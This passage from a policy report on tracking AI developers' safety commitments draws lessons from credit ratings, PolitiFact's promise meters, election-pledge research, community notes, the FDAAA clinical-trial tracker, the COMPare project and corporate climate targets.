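Regulators also removed ratings from many rules that had required some investors to hold highly rated bonds, or to hold more capital against risky ones. Under those rules, even investors could benefit from inflated ratings. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* supports this change but argues that the reforms as a whole failed to make ratings more accurate. Governments should be similarly careful about tying contracts or licences to a tracker's verdicts. Doing so would make a "broken" verdict hurt developers more, but it would also give them more reason to influence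 the verdict.

### Who should pay for a tracker

Every source of money gives somebody a way to influence the verdicts.

| Who pays | Main risk of capture | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A harsh verdict loses a client | Fixed fees in advance, and publication of every verdict |
| Users, such as insurers and investors | Verdicts favour the subscribers' own interests | Many subscribers, and free public access to verdicts |
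| Philanthropy | Donors own shares in a developer or campaign on AI | Several donors, with their holdings and causes disclosed |
| A levy on all developers | Whoever controls the fund picks a lenient tracker | A fixed formula, and a board independent of the industry |
| The state | Officials cut the budget or protect a favoured company | Funding for several years, and published methods |

Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends ratings paid for by issuers, the equivalent of a tracker paid for by developers. It argues that these ratings give the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that even during the financial crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. But an agency can rank bonds correctly and still overrate all of them. Overrating would be a serious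 fault in a tracker, since readers want to know whether a company kept its promise as well as whether it did better than its rivals.

Users have their own reasons to want a generous verdict. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suited investors who wanted the extra income without holding more capital against the risk. An insurer that had already covered a developer might likewise prefer not to see a "broken" verdict. Charging users also creates pressure to keep verdicts behind a paywall, where they would do little to inform the public.

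Philanthropists pay for much of today's tracking of AI developers. They do not need a favourable verdict unless they have a stake in the developer being tracked. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied a similar conflict in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. A donor with a large holding in an AI developer could influence a tracker in the same way, perhaps without asking for anything.

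Under a levy, every large developer would pay a fixed amount into a fund that chooses the tracker, so a developer's payment wouldn't depend on the tracker's verdict. In a model by Wang and Xu (2015), rating agencies paid by a third party report truthfully. However, the model doesn't show that the third party would stay independent, and a small group of developers would have a strong incentive to seek influence over the fund.

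A levy would require a law, which the government could later repeal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors in the United States, gets most of its money from fees on public companies. Even so, its future was uncertain enough in 2025 that a group of five law professors twice published statements defending it, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joel Seligman and the Shadow SEC* (2026). The professors also criticised cuts to the SEC's staff and budget.

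For now, the best choice is probably several donors with no stake in the developers, each giving a limited share of the budget several years in advance. A levy could later provide steadier money, but the tracker should keep some private funding so that it can continue if the government ends the levy.

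## Fact-checkers and political promise trackers

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, has tracked the campaign promises of every president since Barack Obama took office in 2009. Its promise meters do nearly the same job as a tracker of AI developers' promises would. Political scientists have judged thousands of similar promises by stricter methods, which can be compared with PolitiFact's.

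### How a promise gets onto the meter

PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* defines a promise as "a prospective statement of an action or outcome that is verifiable". Reporters look for promises in speeches, television appearances, position papers and campaign websites. Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, explained in the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025) that they count only promises the candidate made before the election. The MAGA-Meter therefore leaves out Donald Trump's statements about Greenland and the Panama Canal, which he first made after he won. AI developers have no equivalent cutoff date, so a tracker of their promises has to keep adding new ones.

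The first meter, the Obameter, started with 505 promises, more than the staff could follow. Ten months later, 304 of them still had their original label, "No Action", largely because the reporters had been busy checking claims about health care. A news outlet then took the label literally and reported that Obama had not acted on more than 300 promises. PolitiFact knew this was wrong and renamed the label "Not Yet Rated", as Adair (2009) admitted in *A new Obameter category*. An AI tracker with a backlog could easily cause the same misunderstanding about a company.

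PolitiFact has since used shorter lists, with 102 promises for Trump's first term, 99 for Joe Biden and 75 for Trump's second term. According to Poynter (2016), PolitiFact looked for promises that had reached many people and were likely to influence their votes. A shorter list is easier to maintain, but which promises are included can affect the result. Suppose a president keeps 40 of 100 major promises and 70 of 100 minor ones. The president would score 55% on the full list but 40% on a list of only the major promises.

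The editors also have to choose which version of a promise to judge. During the 2016 campaign, Trump first promised to ban all Muslims from entering the country, then to ban citizens of countries with links to terrorism, and finally to introduce "extreme vetting". A primary voter may have heard a very different promise from someone who decided in November. PolitiFact planned to summarise each promise's history on its page. This is easier for AI promises, because companies usually put the important ones in dated documents.

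### Results count and effort does not

PolitiFact gives a promise one of three final ratings. "Promise Kept" means the president mostly or completely fulfilled it. "Compromise" means he achieved much less than he promised but still something significant. Anything less is "Promise Broken". Until a final rating is possible, PolitiFact rates the promise "In the Works" or "Stalled".

The ratings depend on outcomes rather than the president's effort. Biden asked Congress for a $15 minimum wage and did not get it, so under this rule he broke his promise. PolitiFact's *The Obameter* explains that the staff chose the rule because they could not judge whether a politician had meant to keep a promise or had tried hard enough.

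Under the same rule, a president can get credit for keeping a promise he tried and failed to break. PolitiFact rated Trump's promise not to cut Social Security as kept, even though it wrote that he had "tried multiple times to break" it. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the press, criticises this verdict in *PolitiFact’s “Trump-O-Meter” is an embarrassing encapsulation of the problem with modern media* and accuses PolitiFact of being more lenient with Trump than with Obama. Media Matters' best example is the "kept" rating for Trump's promise that people would say "Merry Christmas" at every store, an outcome nobody could have verified.

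Judging promises by their outcomes is fairer to AI developers than to presidents, because a developer doesn't need a vote in Congress to test its own model. But the outcome to judge is whether the developer did what it promised. A company that promised strong security and then neglected it has broken its promise even if nobody tried to steal the model.

PolitiFact has also described the line between "kept" and "compromise" inconsistently. Its principles count a promise as kept if it is "mostly" fulfilled, but its review of Biden's first year reserved that rating for "full enactment". A promise that was four-fifths fulfilled would be rated "kept" under the first standard but not the second. An AI tracker could avoid this by writing down, when it first records a promise, what would count as keeping it.

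### Three editors and a vote

PolitiFact uses a panel for its better-known ratings of politicians' claims, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, who takes it to two more editors. They discuss whether the claim is literally true, whether it has another reasonable reading, what proof the speaker gave and how PolitiFact rated similar claims before. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. PolitiFact's description of its promise meters doesn't mention a vote, though disputed promises need one at least as much as these claims do.

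Three judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If each editor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of the time. PolitiFact's editors talk before they vote, so they probably share some errors and gain less than this. A tracker could ask its judges to write down their verdicts before they discuss them. It could then publish how often they agreed at first, which PolitiFact does not do.

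PolitiFact can change a promise's rating at any time during a presidency. A stalled promise can progress again, and PolitiFact will change "kept" to "broken" if the president reverses course. Biden had promised that the White House would not interfere in federal prosecutions, and PolitiFact rated that promise broken after he pardoned his son. Even an end-of-term rating could change if the president won again. Before Obama's second term, Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's deputy editor, said in an interview carried by public radio station WFDD that the staff would keep following his 2008 promises in case any ratings needed to change.

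PolitiFact handles its own mistakes separately. If an error changes a rating, it puts a correction at the top of the article and links to a saved copy of the old version. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) also said that the three editors would meet again before changing a ruling on a claim. A tracker should make the same distinction so readers can tell whether a verdict changed because the company did something new or because the tracker had been wrong.

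### The final scores

The table combines the results for Obama from PolitiFact's *The Obameter* with those for Trump and Biden from Jacobson and Putterman (2025), in *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?*

| President | Promises tracked | Kept | Compromise | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (two terms) | 533 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Trump (first term) | 102 | 24% | 23% | 54% |
| Biden | 99 | 33% | 32% | 34% |

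Obama appears twice as reliable as Trump, but he had eight years to keep his promises, and many of them were very specific. Jacobson warns against comparing presidents directly. The scores also depend heavily on how compromises are counted. Biden kept a third of his promises, or about two-thirds if a compromise counts as success.

A high score doesn't mean a presidency went well, either. Biden received a "compromise" rating on affordable housing although the shortage grew worse during his term. Voters in 2024 cared much more about inflation than about many of the COVID-19 promises he had made four years earlier. Safety promises can also go out of date, so a company could keep all its promises about an older generation of models and have none that cover current risks.

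Scores are even harder to interpret before a term ends. In January 2026, Trump told an audience in Detroit that he had kept all his promises. PolitiFact put the share at about 19% (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026, *Trump said he kept all of his promises. Our MAGA-Meter disagrees*). By August, PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* listed 15 promises as kept, three as compromises, three as broken, 32 as in the works and 22 as stalled. Trump had kept 71% of the 21 promises with a verdict, but only 20% of all 75. The 71% is probably too flattering, because a president can keep some promises on his first day, as Trump did by pardoning the January 6 defendants, while passing a law takes much longer. A tracker should publish the count for all five categories and leave out the percentage.

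### What political scientists count

Academic researchers avoid much of the selection problem by starting from party manifestos and recording every promise they can test. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries.

To count as a pledge, a statement had to commit the party to an action or outcome that a researcher could later confirm or rule out. The strength of the language mattered less. Saying "we support" a specific tax cut was enough, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" was not, because nobody could test it. By this rule, some firmly worded sentences in an AI company's safety policy would not count as commitments.

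In a 2016 manuscript of the study, which covered 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues tested how reliably people could apply these rules. Nine researchers marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99, but on average two researchers had both marked only 74% of these. Seven researchers then judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, and the average pair agreed on 93% of them.

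Deciding what counted as a promise was therefore harder than deciding whether a party had kept it. But the second test was easier than a tracker's work, because one country expert had already collected the evidence and given everyone the same file. In the White House study, by contrast, the two scorers agreed on only 76% of items. An AI tracker could copy both tests by having two people separately extract promises from the same policy and two more judge them from the same file.

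Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges. The rate was 86% in Britain, where one party governed alone throughout the period studied, and lower in countries where parties had to share power. For American presidents' parties it was just over 60%, roughly matching the meters' results if compromises count as success.

Some of those pledges were easy to keep because they only required the government to leave things as they were. Parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of these. Without them, the overall rate falls from 59% to 56%. The effect could be much larger for AI companies, which often promise to continue what they already do, so a tracker should mark such promises.

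Parties that lost elections also saw many of their pledges fulfilled (45% in Germany). Sometimes the winners had promised the same thing, and some policies were so uncontroversial that any government would have adopted them. A kept promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise changed anything. A tracker could roughly estimate a promise's effect by checking whether companies that never made it behaved the same way.

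### Why voters disagree with the researchers

Most people have a lower opinion of politicians' promises than these figures suggest. In 31 of the 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

The researchers and the public are partly answering different questions. The study counts a promise to make a small change to a farm subsidy the same as a promise to end a war, treats partial fulfilment as success, and leaves out vague promises, which voters may remember best. Broken promises are also more memorable, and Naurin, Royed and Thomson note in *Party Mandates and Democracy* (2019) that they can lead to a sense of betrayal. But Thomson and colleagues report that people are often accurate when asked about a particular promise. That is a good reason for a tracker to show individual promises, with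 the most important first.

### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

In 2013 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers' verdicts were too arbitrary to be useful. Fact-checkers choose which statements to examine, so their totals do not fairly represent what a politician says. They must also decide how to divide a sentence that contains several claims, and they sometimes rate predictions or disputed claims about causes as if they were simple facts.

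PolitiFact says it picks claims from both parties "without keeping count", and more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. Its list of "false" ratings therefore can't show which party lies more. A tracker can avoid most of this selection problem by recording every checkable promise in a fixed set of documents, as the pledge researchers do.

Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from a few bad examples, some of them from outlets that did not check facts regularly. She presented evidence that established fact-checkers usually reached consistent verdicts. She thus answered the charge that verdicts are arbitrary, but not the criticism of how fact-checkers select claims to check.

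Later studies of how often fact-checkers agree seem to contradict each other. Chloe Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that they rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on claims in the middle of the scale. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for investigating rumours, and found only one real conflict among 749 matching claims.

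Much of the difference comes from how the studies counted agreement. Lee's team reached its figure after adjusting for small differences between the two rating scales. Before that, the ratings matched on only about 70% of the claims. A strict comparison counts "false" and "mostly false" as a disagreement, while a looser one does not. The studies also covered different kinds of claims. Lim studied politicians' statements, which are often half true, while many of the claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact check are viral hoaxes, which are usually false. PolitiFact's own editors told the American Press Institute that they sometimes split between neighbouring ratings, such as "half true" and "mostly true".

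AI promises include both easy and hard cases. Two trackers would almost certainly agree that xAI missed its May 2025 deadline, but they could easily disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were enough. High agreement on a list full of missed deadlines would be little evidence of agreement on the harder verdicts, so a tracker should report agreement separately for each kind of promise.

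### Do politicians behave better when someone is checking?

The best-known test took place before the November 2012 elections. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler randomly assigned 1,169 legislators from nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner to three groups. They sent one group letters warning that a bad rating from fact-checkers could damage a politician's reputation and chances of re-election. The second group got letters that mentioned a study of politicians' accuracy but not these risks, and the third got no letter.

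About 1% of the legislators who got the warning received a negative PolitiFact rating or had their accuracy questioned in the news, compared with a little under 3% of the rest. The warning thus seems to have cut the risk by more than half.

But these percentages represent very few people. Each group had about 390 legislators, and only four or five of those warned were caught, compared with about twenty in the other two groups combined. The study measured whether legislators were caught, which is not quite the same as whether they told the truth. PolitiFact was active in all nine states, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder about fact-checking, not of fact-checking itself.

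Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio later worked with Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation, to test fact-checking by randomly selecting which members of parliament would have their false statements checked. Those politicians made fewer false statements in the following weeks, but they also seemed to avoid checkable claims. AI companies could respond to a tracker in the same way, by making vaguer promises.

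A bad rating may also lose a politician few votes. In experiments during the 2016 campaign, Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues showed people corrections of Trump's false claims. Even his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs, but they liked him no less. Like the evidence from eBay, this suggests that an AI tracker shouldn't rely on the general public to punish a broken promise.

The letters are worth copying. A tracker could write to a company a month before each promise falls due, which would take little effort. The letter could remind a company that had forgotten its promise, and a company that had already kept it could say so, which could prevent a wrongful "broken" verdict.

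### Who checks the fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network has a code of principles with 31 criteria. Member organisations must apply the same standards to all sides, name their sources, explain their funding and methods, and correct mistakes openly. An outside assessor reviews each application, and the network publishes the result. Anyone who thinks a member is violating the code can complain to the network.

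Margot Susca assessed PolitiFact in November 2023 and found that it met every criterion. However, she was concerned that it did not explain how much it earned from its partnerships with Facebook's owner, Meta, and TikTok's then owner, ByteDance. She was also concerned that its corrections policy was hard to find on its website.

The assessment was useful but not very demanding. Susca reviewed a dozen articles from about three months, when PolitiFact was publishing at least ten fact-checks a week. She discussed only one article, about a claim by Kamala Harris, before confirming that PolitiFact did not support any party or politician. A stricter assessor would have drawn a larger random sample and rated some of the claims again without seeing PolitiFact's verdicts.

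The code's funding rule also has a gap. Independent organisations must list every source that provides at least 5% of their revenue, but a unit of a larger organisation only has to state who owns it. PolitiFact belongs to the Poynter Institute, so it qualified for the weaker rule. It voluntarily names donors who give more than $1,000 and organisations that provide more than 5% of its revenue, and it refuses money from politicians, parties and anonymous donors.

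Poynter also runs the network, so the same institute owns PolitiFact and oversees its certification. Holan, by then PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, left in 2023 to direct the network. The outside assessor reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. If AI trackers set up a similar code, no tracker's owner should control the body that enforces it.

Even so, the code appears to have improved PolitiFact's practices. Holan wrote in *PolitiFact's fact-checking methodology* that the code's principles had "deeply" informed a major revision of the site's published methods. Fact-checkers also had a financial reason to follow the code, because Meta hired only those that the network had certified.

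### Meta leaves and the crowd takes over

Meta began paying outside fact-checkers in 2016. It flagged suspicious posts on Facebook, and PolitiFact and others judged whether the posts were accurate. Meta then decided what to do, and often showed false posts to fewer people. Meta became the largest source of income for many fact-checkers.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The fact-checkers objected that they had only rated posts and that Meta had chosen the penalties. The American programme closed that April. One customer had removed a large part of the field's income with a single decision. The 10% rule for bond rating agencies is meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

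Meta replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users, a system it copied from X, formerly Twitter. Contributors propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide everything, so X's software looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's political leaning as inferred from past ratings, and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note once the software has allowed for its slant. X generally shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.4.

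Suppose *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and the two camps have leanings of +1 and −1. If everyone rates a note 1 (helpful), the best fit is *i*ₙ = 0.5 with no slant, and X shows the note. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, the best fit is *i*ₙ = 0 with a slant of 0.5, so the note stays hidden, even if the first camp supplies 80 of 100 ratings.

Requiring agreement between opposing camps makes it hard for one side to control which notes appear, but X never shows most proposed notes, and those it does show can arrive after a false post has spread. The camps may never agree on bitterly disputed subjects. Meta's version is also weaker than the fact-checking programme it replaced, because a note does not reduce how many people see the post.

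Crowd-written notes would be a poor way to decide whether an AI company broke its promise. Few people will read a 40-page safety framework, and a company has thousands of employees who could vote on the notes. The notes could still help a tracker find evidence, such as a changed web page. The tracker could also use the idea behind the formula when it chooses people to settle disputes, because a "broken" verdict would be more convincing if both a critic of the industry and someone who usually defends it agreed.

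PolitiFact has survived the loss of Meta's American fact-checking programme. It had other income from readers, grants, advertising and media partners. In the autumn of 2026 it was still rating politicians' claims and revising its promise meter, including the entries on Trump's tariff pledges after the Supreme Court limited his power to impose tariffs, according to its *Tracking politicians' promises*.

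## Trackers of clinical trial results and corporate climate targets

PolitiFact's reporters have to judge every promise themselves. A computer can do much of that work when a law sets the deadline and a public registry shows who has met it, as with many American clinical trials. Companies usually set their own climate targets, and few people check the results. Both fields offer some evidence on when publicity alone changes what organisations do.

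### A deadline that software can check

Companies and researchers often leave disappointing trials unpublished, which makes treatments look better than they are. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007, or FDAAA, requires sponsors of certain drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within 12 months of the date they finish measuring the trial's main outcome. The FDA can fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule took effect in January 2017.

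The FDA did not publish a list of trials with overdue results, so Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford built one, the FDAAA TrialsTracker. It went live in February 2018, as campaigners complained to the FDA that the agency had issued no fines, according to RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory specialists.

The tracker's software downloads the registry, picks out the trials the law covers and calculates when each result is due. It lists every overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, and adds up the fines the FDA could have imposed. At the site's rate of $11,569 a day, each year of delay could cost a sponsor about $4.2 million per trial.

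The team resolved most doubts in the sponsor's favour. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that the software waits an extra 30 days before calling a trial overdue, in case the registry is slow to post the results. If a sponsor has permission to delay, the software allows the maximum of two years. The law also makes sponsors responsible for keeping their registry entries accurate, so if the tracker uses a wrong date that a sponsor entered, the sponsor is responsible for the error.

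Software could check a few of AI developers' promises in the same way, such as a promise to publish a system card with each new model. But no registry lists their promises and due dates, so somebody would first have to enter them by hand.

### Did naming late sponsors work?

By September 2019, the deadline for reporting results had passed for 4,209 trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and late for another 23%. The other 1,523 had no results. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018, although the tracker was naming late sponsors throughout.

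Companies reported on time more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did so far more often than those with few. The US government's trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%. Many late sponsors were therefore probably disorganised rather than hiding bad news, and a public list can help them by showing which trials they have forgotten. But once overdue, company trials were more likely than others to stay unreported, which is harder to explain by disorganisation.

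An earlier study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had reported 13% of trials on time between 2008 and 2012. Part of the rise to 41% may reflect a difference in samples, because the earlier study included some trials that the law did not cover. The tracker also started just as the first trials fell due under the new rule, so nobody can separate the effect of publicity from the effect of clearer law.

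The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, slightly better than the 36% in the Oxford team's 2019 data. The two analyses selected trials differently, and some of the older trials have had many more years to report, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Reporting also improved at 40 universities while Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a student group, tracked them. The universities' unreported trials fell from 138 in 2019 to 101 in 2021, even though the number of trials in the database more than tripled, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. However, UAEM had no comparison group of untracked universities, which might have improved just as much.

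A live list will probably work better than a single study. The tracker's creators argued, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *FDAAA Trials Tracker* (2018), that a sponsor can improve its public rating immediately by posting its results, whereas a published paper never changes. Reporters can also use the list, as the magazine Science did when it named leading research institutions with poor records, including Boston Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine.

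An experiment could test whether any of this changes sponsors' behaviour. The tracker could write to a random half of the late sponsors, as Nyhan and Reifler did with state legislators, then count how many in each half post results within three months.

### A regulator that rarely punishes

When a sponsor is late reporting trial results, the FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice. If the sponsor ignores it, the agency can publish a notice of noncompliance and then impose fines. According to RAPS, the FDA sent only 58 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2021, when it issued its first public notice. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the totals had reached 232 pre-notices and eight public notices by spring 2026, with no fines. DeVito and his co-authors estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by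 September 2019.

The FDA said in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. That October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The public notices may work well even without fines. UAEM described the first five as "highly successful in yielding compliance". A sponsor that ignores a website may respond when the regulator names it and a fine could follow. But there were only five cases, the FDA chose them, and UAEM campaigns for more enforcement. Other researchers have proposed that the FDA publish its pre-notices too, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting*. This would cost little. If the agency published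 them in stages, outsiders could compare sponsors it had named with those it had not.

A legal duty probably helps even when the regulator is weak. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that British universities had registered in the United States, most of which American law did not cover. Only 1.6% had reported results in line with the World Health Organization's best practice. The WHO standard is stricter than the American law, and some of the universities may have published results elsewhere, but the gap between 1.6% and 41% is very large.

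Many trial results still go missing when the duty to report them is weakly enforced. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that in Europe, which has its own reporting rules, sponsors post only 48% of results by the legal deadline, and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. The fines in California's AI law could likewise become ineffective if the state never imposes one.

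### Fifty-eight letters to medical journals

The TrialsTracker checks whether results exist, but not whether researchers reported what they had planned to measure. Researchers are supposed to choose a trial's outcomes, such as deaths within a year, in advance so that they can't pick the flattering ones later. Suppose they test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A paper that reported only the apparent successes would mislead doctors.

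In late 2015 Goldacre and another Oxford team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes as long as the paper declares the change. The project therefore tested whether the journals were keeping a public commitment.

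Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs.

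The editors raised several objections, and the team answered them publicly.

| Editors' objection | COMPare's answer |
|---|---|
| NEJM had never required authors to comply with CONSORT | CONSORT listed the journal as an endorser |
| NEJM and *JAMA* had no space for every planned outcome | Their papers added an average of 2.9 and 4.1 undeclared outcomes |
| *Annals* considered protocols more reliable than registry entries | COMPare preferred protocols too, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one |
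| *Annals* said COMPare required an exact match of wording | COMPare did not, and its staff checked each outcome by hand |
| *JAMA* found the letters vague and repetitive | Full details were online, and *JAMA* also rejected later letters that included them |
| NEJM said any reader could compare the documents | Each trial took the team between one and seven hours |

NEJM's first objection matters most for tracking AI companies' promises. A journal that never agreed to follow a guideline can't have broken a promise to follow it, even if the journal appears on someone else's list. Trackers should therefore find each company's own statement before recording a commitment.

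NEJM also gave journalists a list of six alleged errors in the team's assessment of one trial. The team replied to each and concluded that the editors were wrong about all six. In one case the editors had apparently confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. No neutral person ruled on the dispute, so the team was judging its own work. But it had published its scoring sheets and the correspondence, so readers willing to spend the time can check who was right.

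The team admitted two scoring errors among the 756 discrepancies it had reported, a rate of 0.26%. The true rate may be higher, because nobody independently rescored all the trials. Still, the authors and editors had strong reason to look for mistakes, and nobody challenged the White House study of AI companies as thoroughly.

COMPare had much less success in changing the journals. The *BMJ* formally corrected the outcomes in one paper. *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication, though it said it had planned this before COMPare complained. Its editors warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments, and after that no *Annals* author responded to the team's criticisms of their outcomes. The workload and the rejections led the team to drop its plan to continue checking new trials.

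The journals decided whether their own readers saw the criticism, but AI developers would not have that control over a tracker that publishes its own verdicts. The tracker would still face the same workload for any promise that takes hours of reading to judge.

### Climate targets that vanished

Finnair announced in 2017 that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the target, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

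Companies often stop reporting on their climate targets without saying whether they met them. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020, using their disclosures to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures. They found that 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them and 320 (31%) stopped reporting without disclosing a result. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a miss, while about 39% stopped reporting.

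Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one. But the researchers calculated from disclosed emissions that 63% of the companies in this group that had promised a fixed cut in total emissions would have missed their targets. If that share applied to all 320, the number of companies that missed would rise from 88 to about 290, or 28% of the total, and a tracker that counted only admitted failures would have overlooked most of them.

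The failures drew little attention. The press covered three of the 88 admitted misses (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) and none of the targets that had disappeared. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. Of the 78 sustainability reports the researchers found from companies that missed their targets, only 26 acknowledged the miss.

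On average, companies that missed their climate targets had no measurable fall in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no increase in shareholder proposals about the environment. One exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower ratings to companies that had missed easy targets.

After companies announced the targets, their media coverage became more positive and their environmental ratings improved, although their share prices did not react. The press covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results. Companies could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

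Most investors and raters may never have heard about the missed targets, so these findings don't prove that they are indifferent to broken promises. Shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose misses did make headlines, fell by 4.2% and 5.8% more than expected around the time of the articles. Both companies then received shareholder proposals about the environment. But these are only two companies, and other news may have moved their shares.

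All three companies in the news had admitted their failures, so the press mainly exposed companies that were already being honest. An AI tracker could easily make the same mistake if it relied on developers' own reports. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, while a company that said nothing about its testing would have attracted no criticism.

### Who keeps the list

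The TrialsTracker keeps listing a sponsor with an overdue trial, and counting the days the trial is late, when the sponsor says nothing. Companies control most of the record of their climate targets, so one that says nothing about an old target usually disappears from view. Clinical trials also have a fixed deadline and a regulator that can act, even if it seldom does.

The comparison can't show that trial sponsors behaved better because of the registry and the law. Posting a table of results is far cheaper than cutting a company's emissions. The studies also measured different things, and the climate study relied on self-reported progress from companies that had chosen to set targets. Some of those companies may have missed their targets because of the pandemic, although only 15% of the targets that disappeared did so in 2020.

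Comparisons within the climate study have similar problems. Companies with more press coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. The coverage may have pressured them to stick to their targets, or companies that were doing well may have sought more coverage.

About 34% of targets vanished in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer silence to admitting failure. Or companies in countries without such rules may exaggerate their successes. Either way, a general duty to disclose is not enough if a company can leave out the result of a particular promise.

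The researchers suggest that companies announce their results on a set date, as they do with earnings, so that journalists know when to look. AI developers could do the same for their safety promises. Until they do, a tracker can publish its own calendar of due dates, keep every unanswered promise on it, and ask developers about those first.

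## How the cases compare, and a design for a commitments record

The table compares the systems described so far. "AI scorecards" covers the White House study, the Seoul tracker and the AI Safety Index.

| Case | Who pays | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides | Right of reply | How entries change or expire | What follows a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scorecards | Mostly philanthropists | Companies' public documents; the Index also uses news reports, test results and a survey | Researchers or outside reviewers | None before publication | New editions replace old grades | Bad press |
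| California's SB 53 | The state | The company, under subpoena if necessary | A court | A full legal defence | The company may amend its framework openly | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| eBay ratings | The marketplace | Buyers | Each buyer | Until 2008, sellers could rate buyers badly in return | A seller can start again under a new name | Lower prices |
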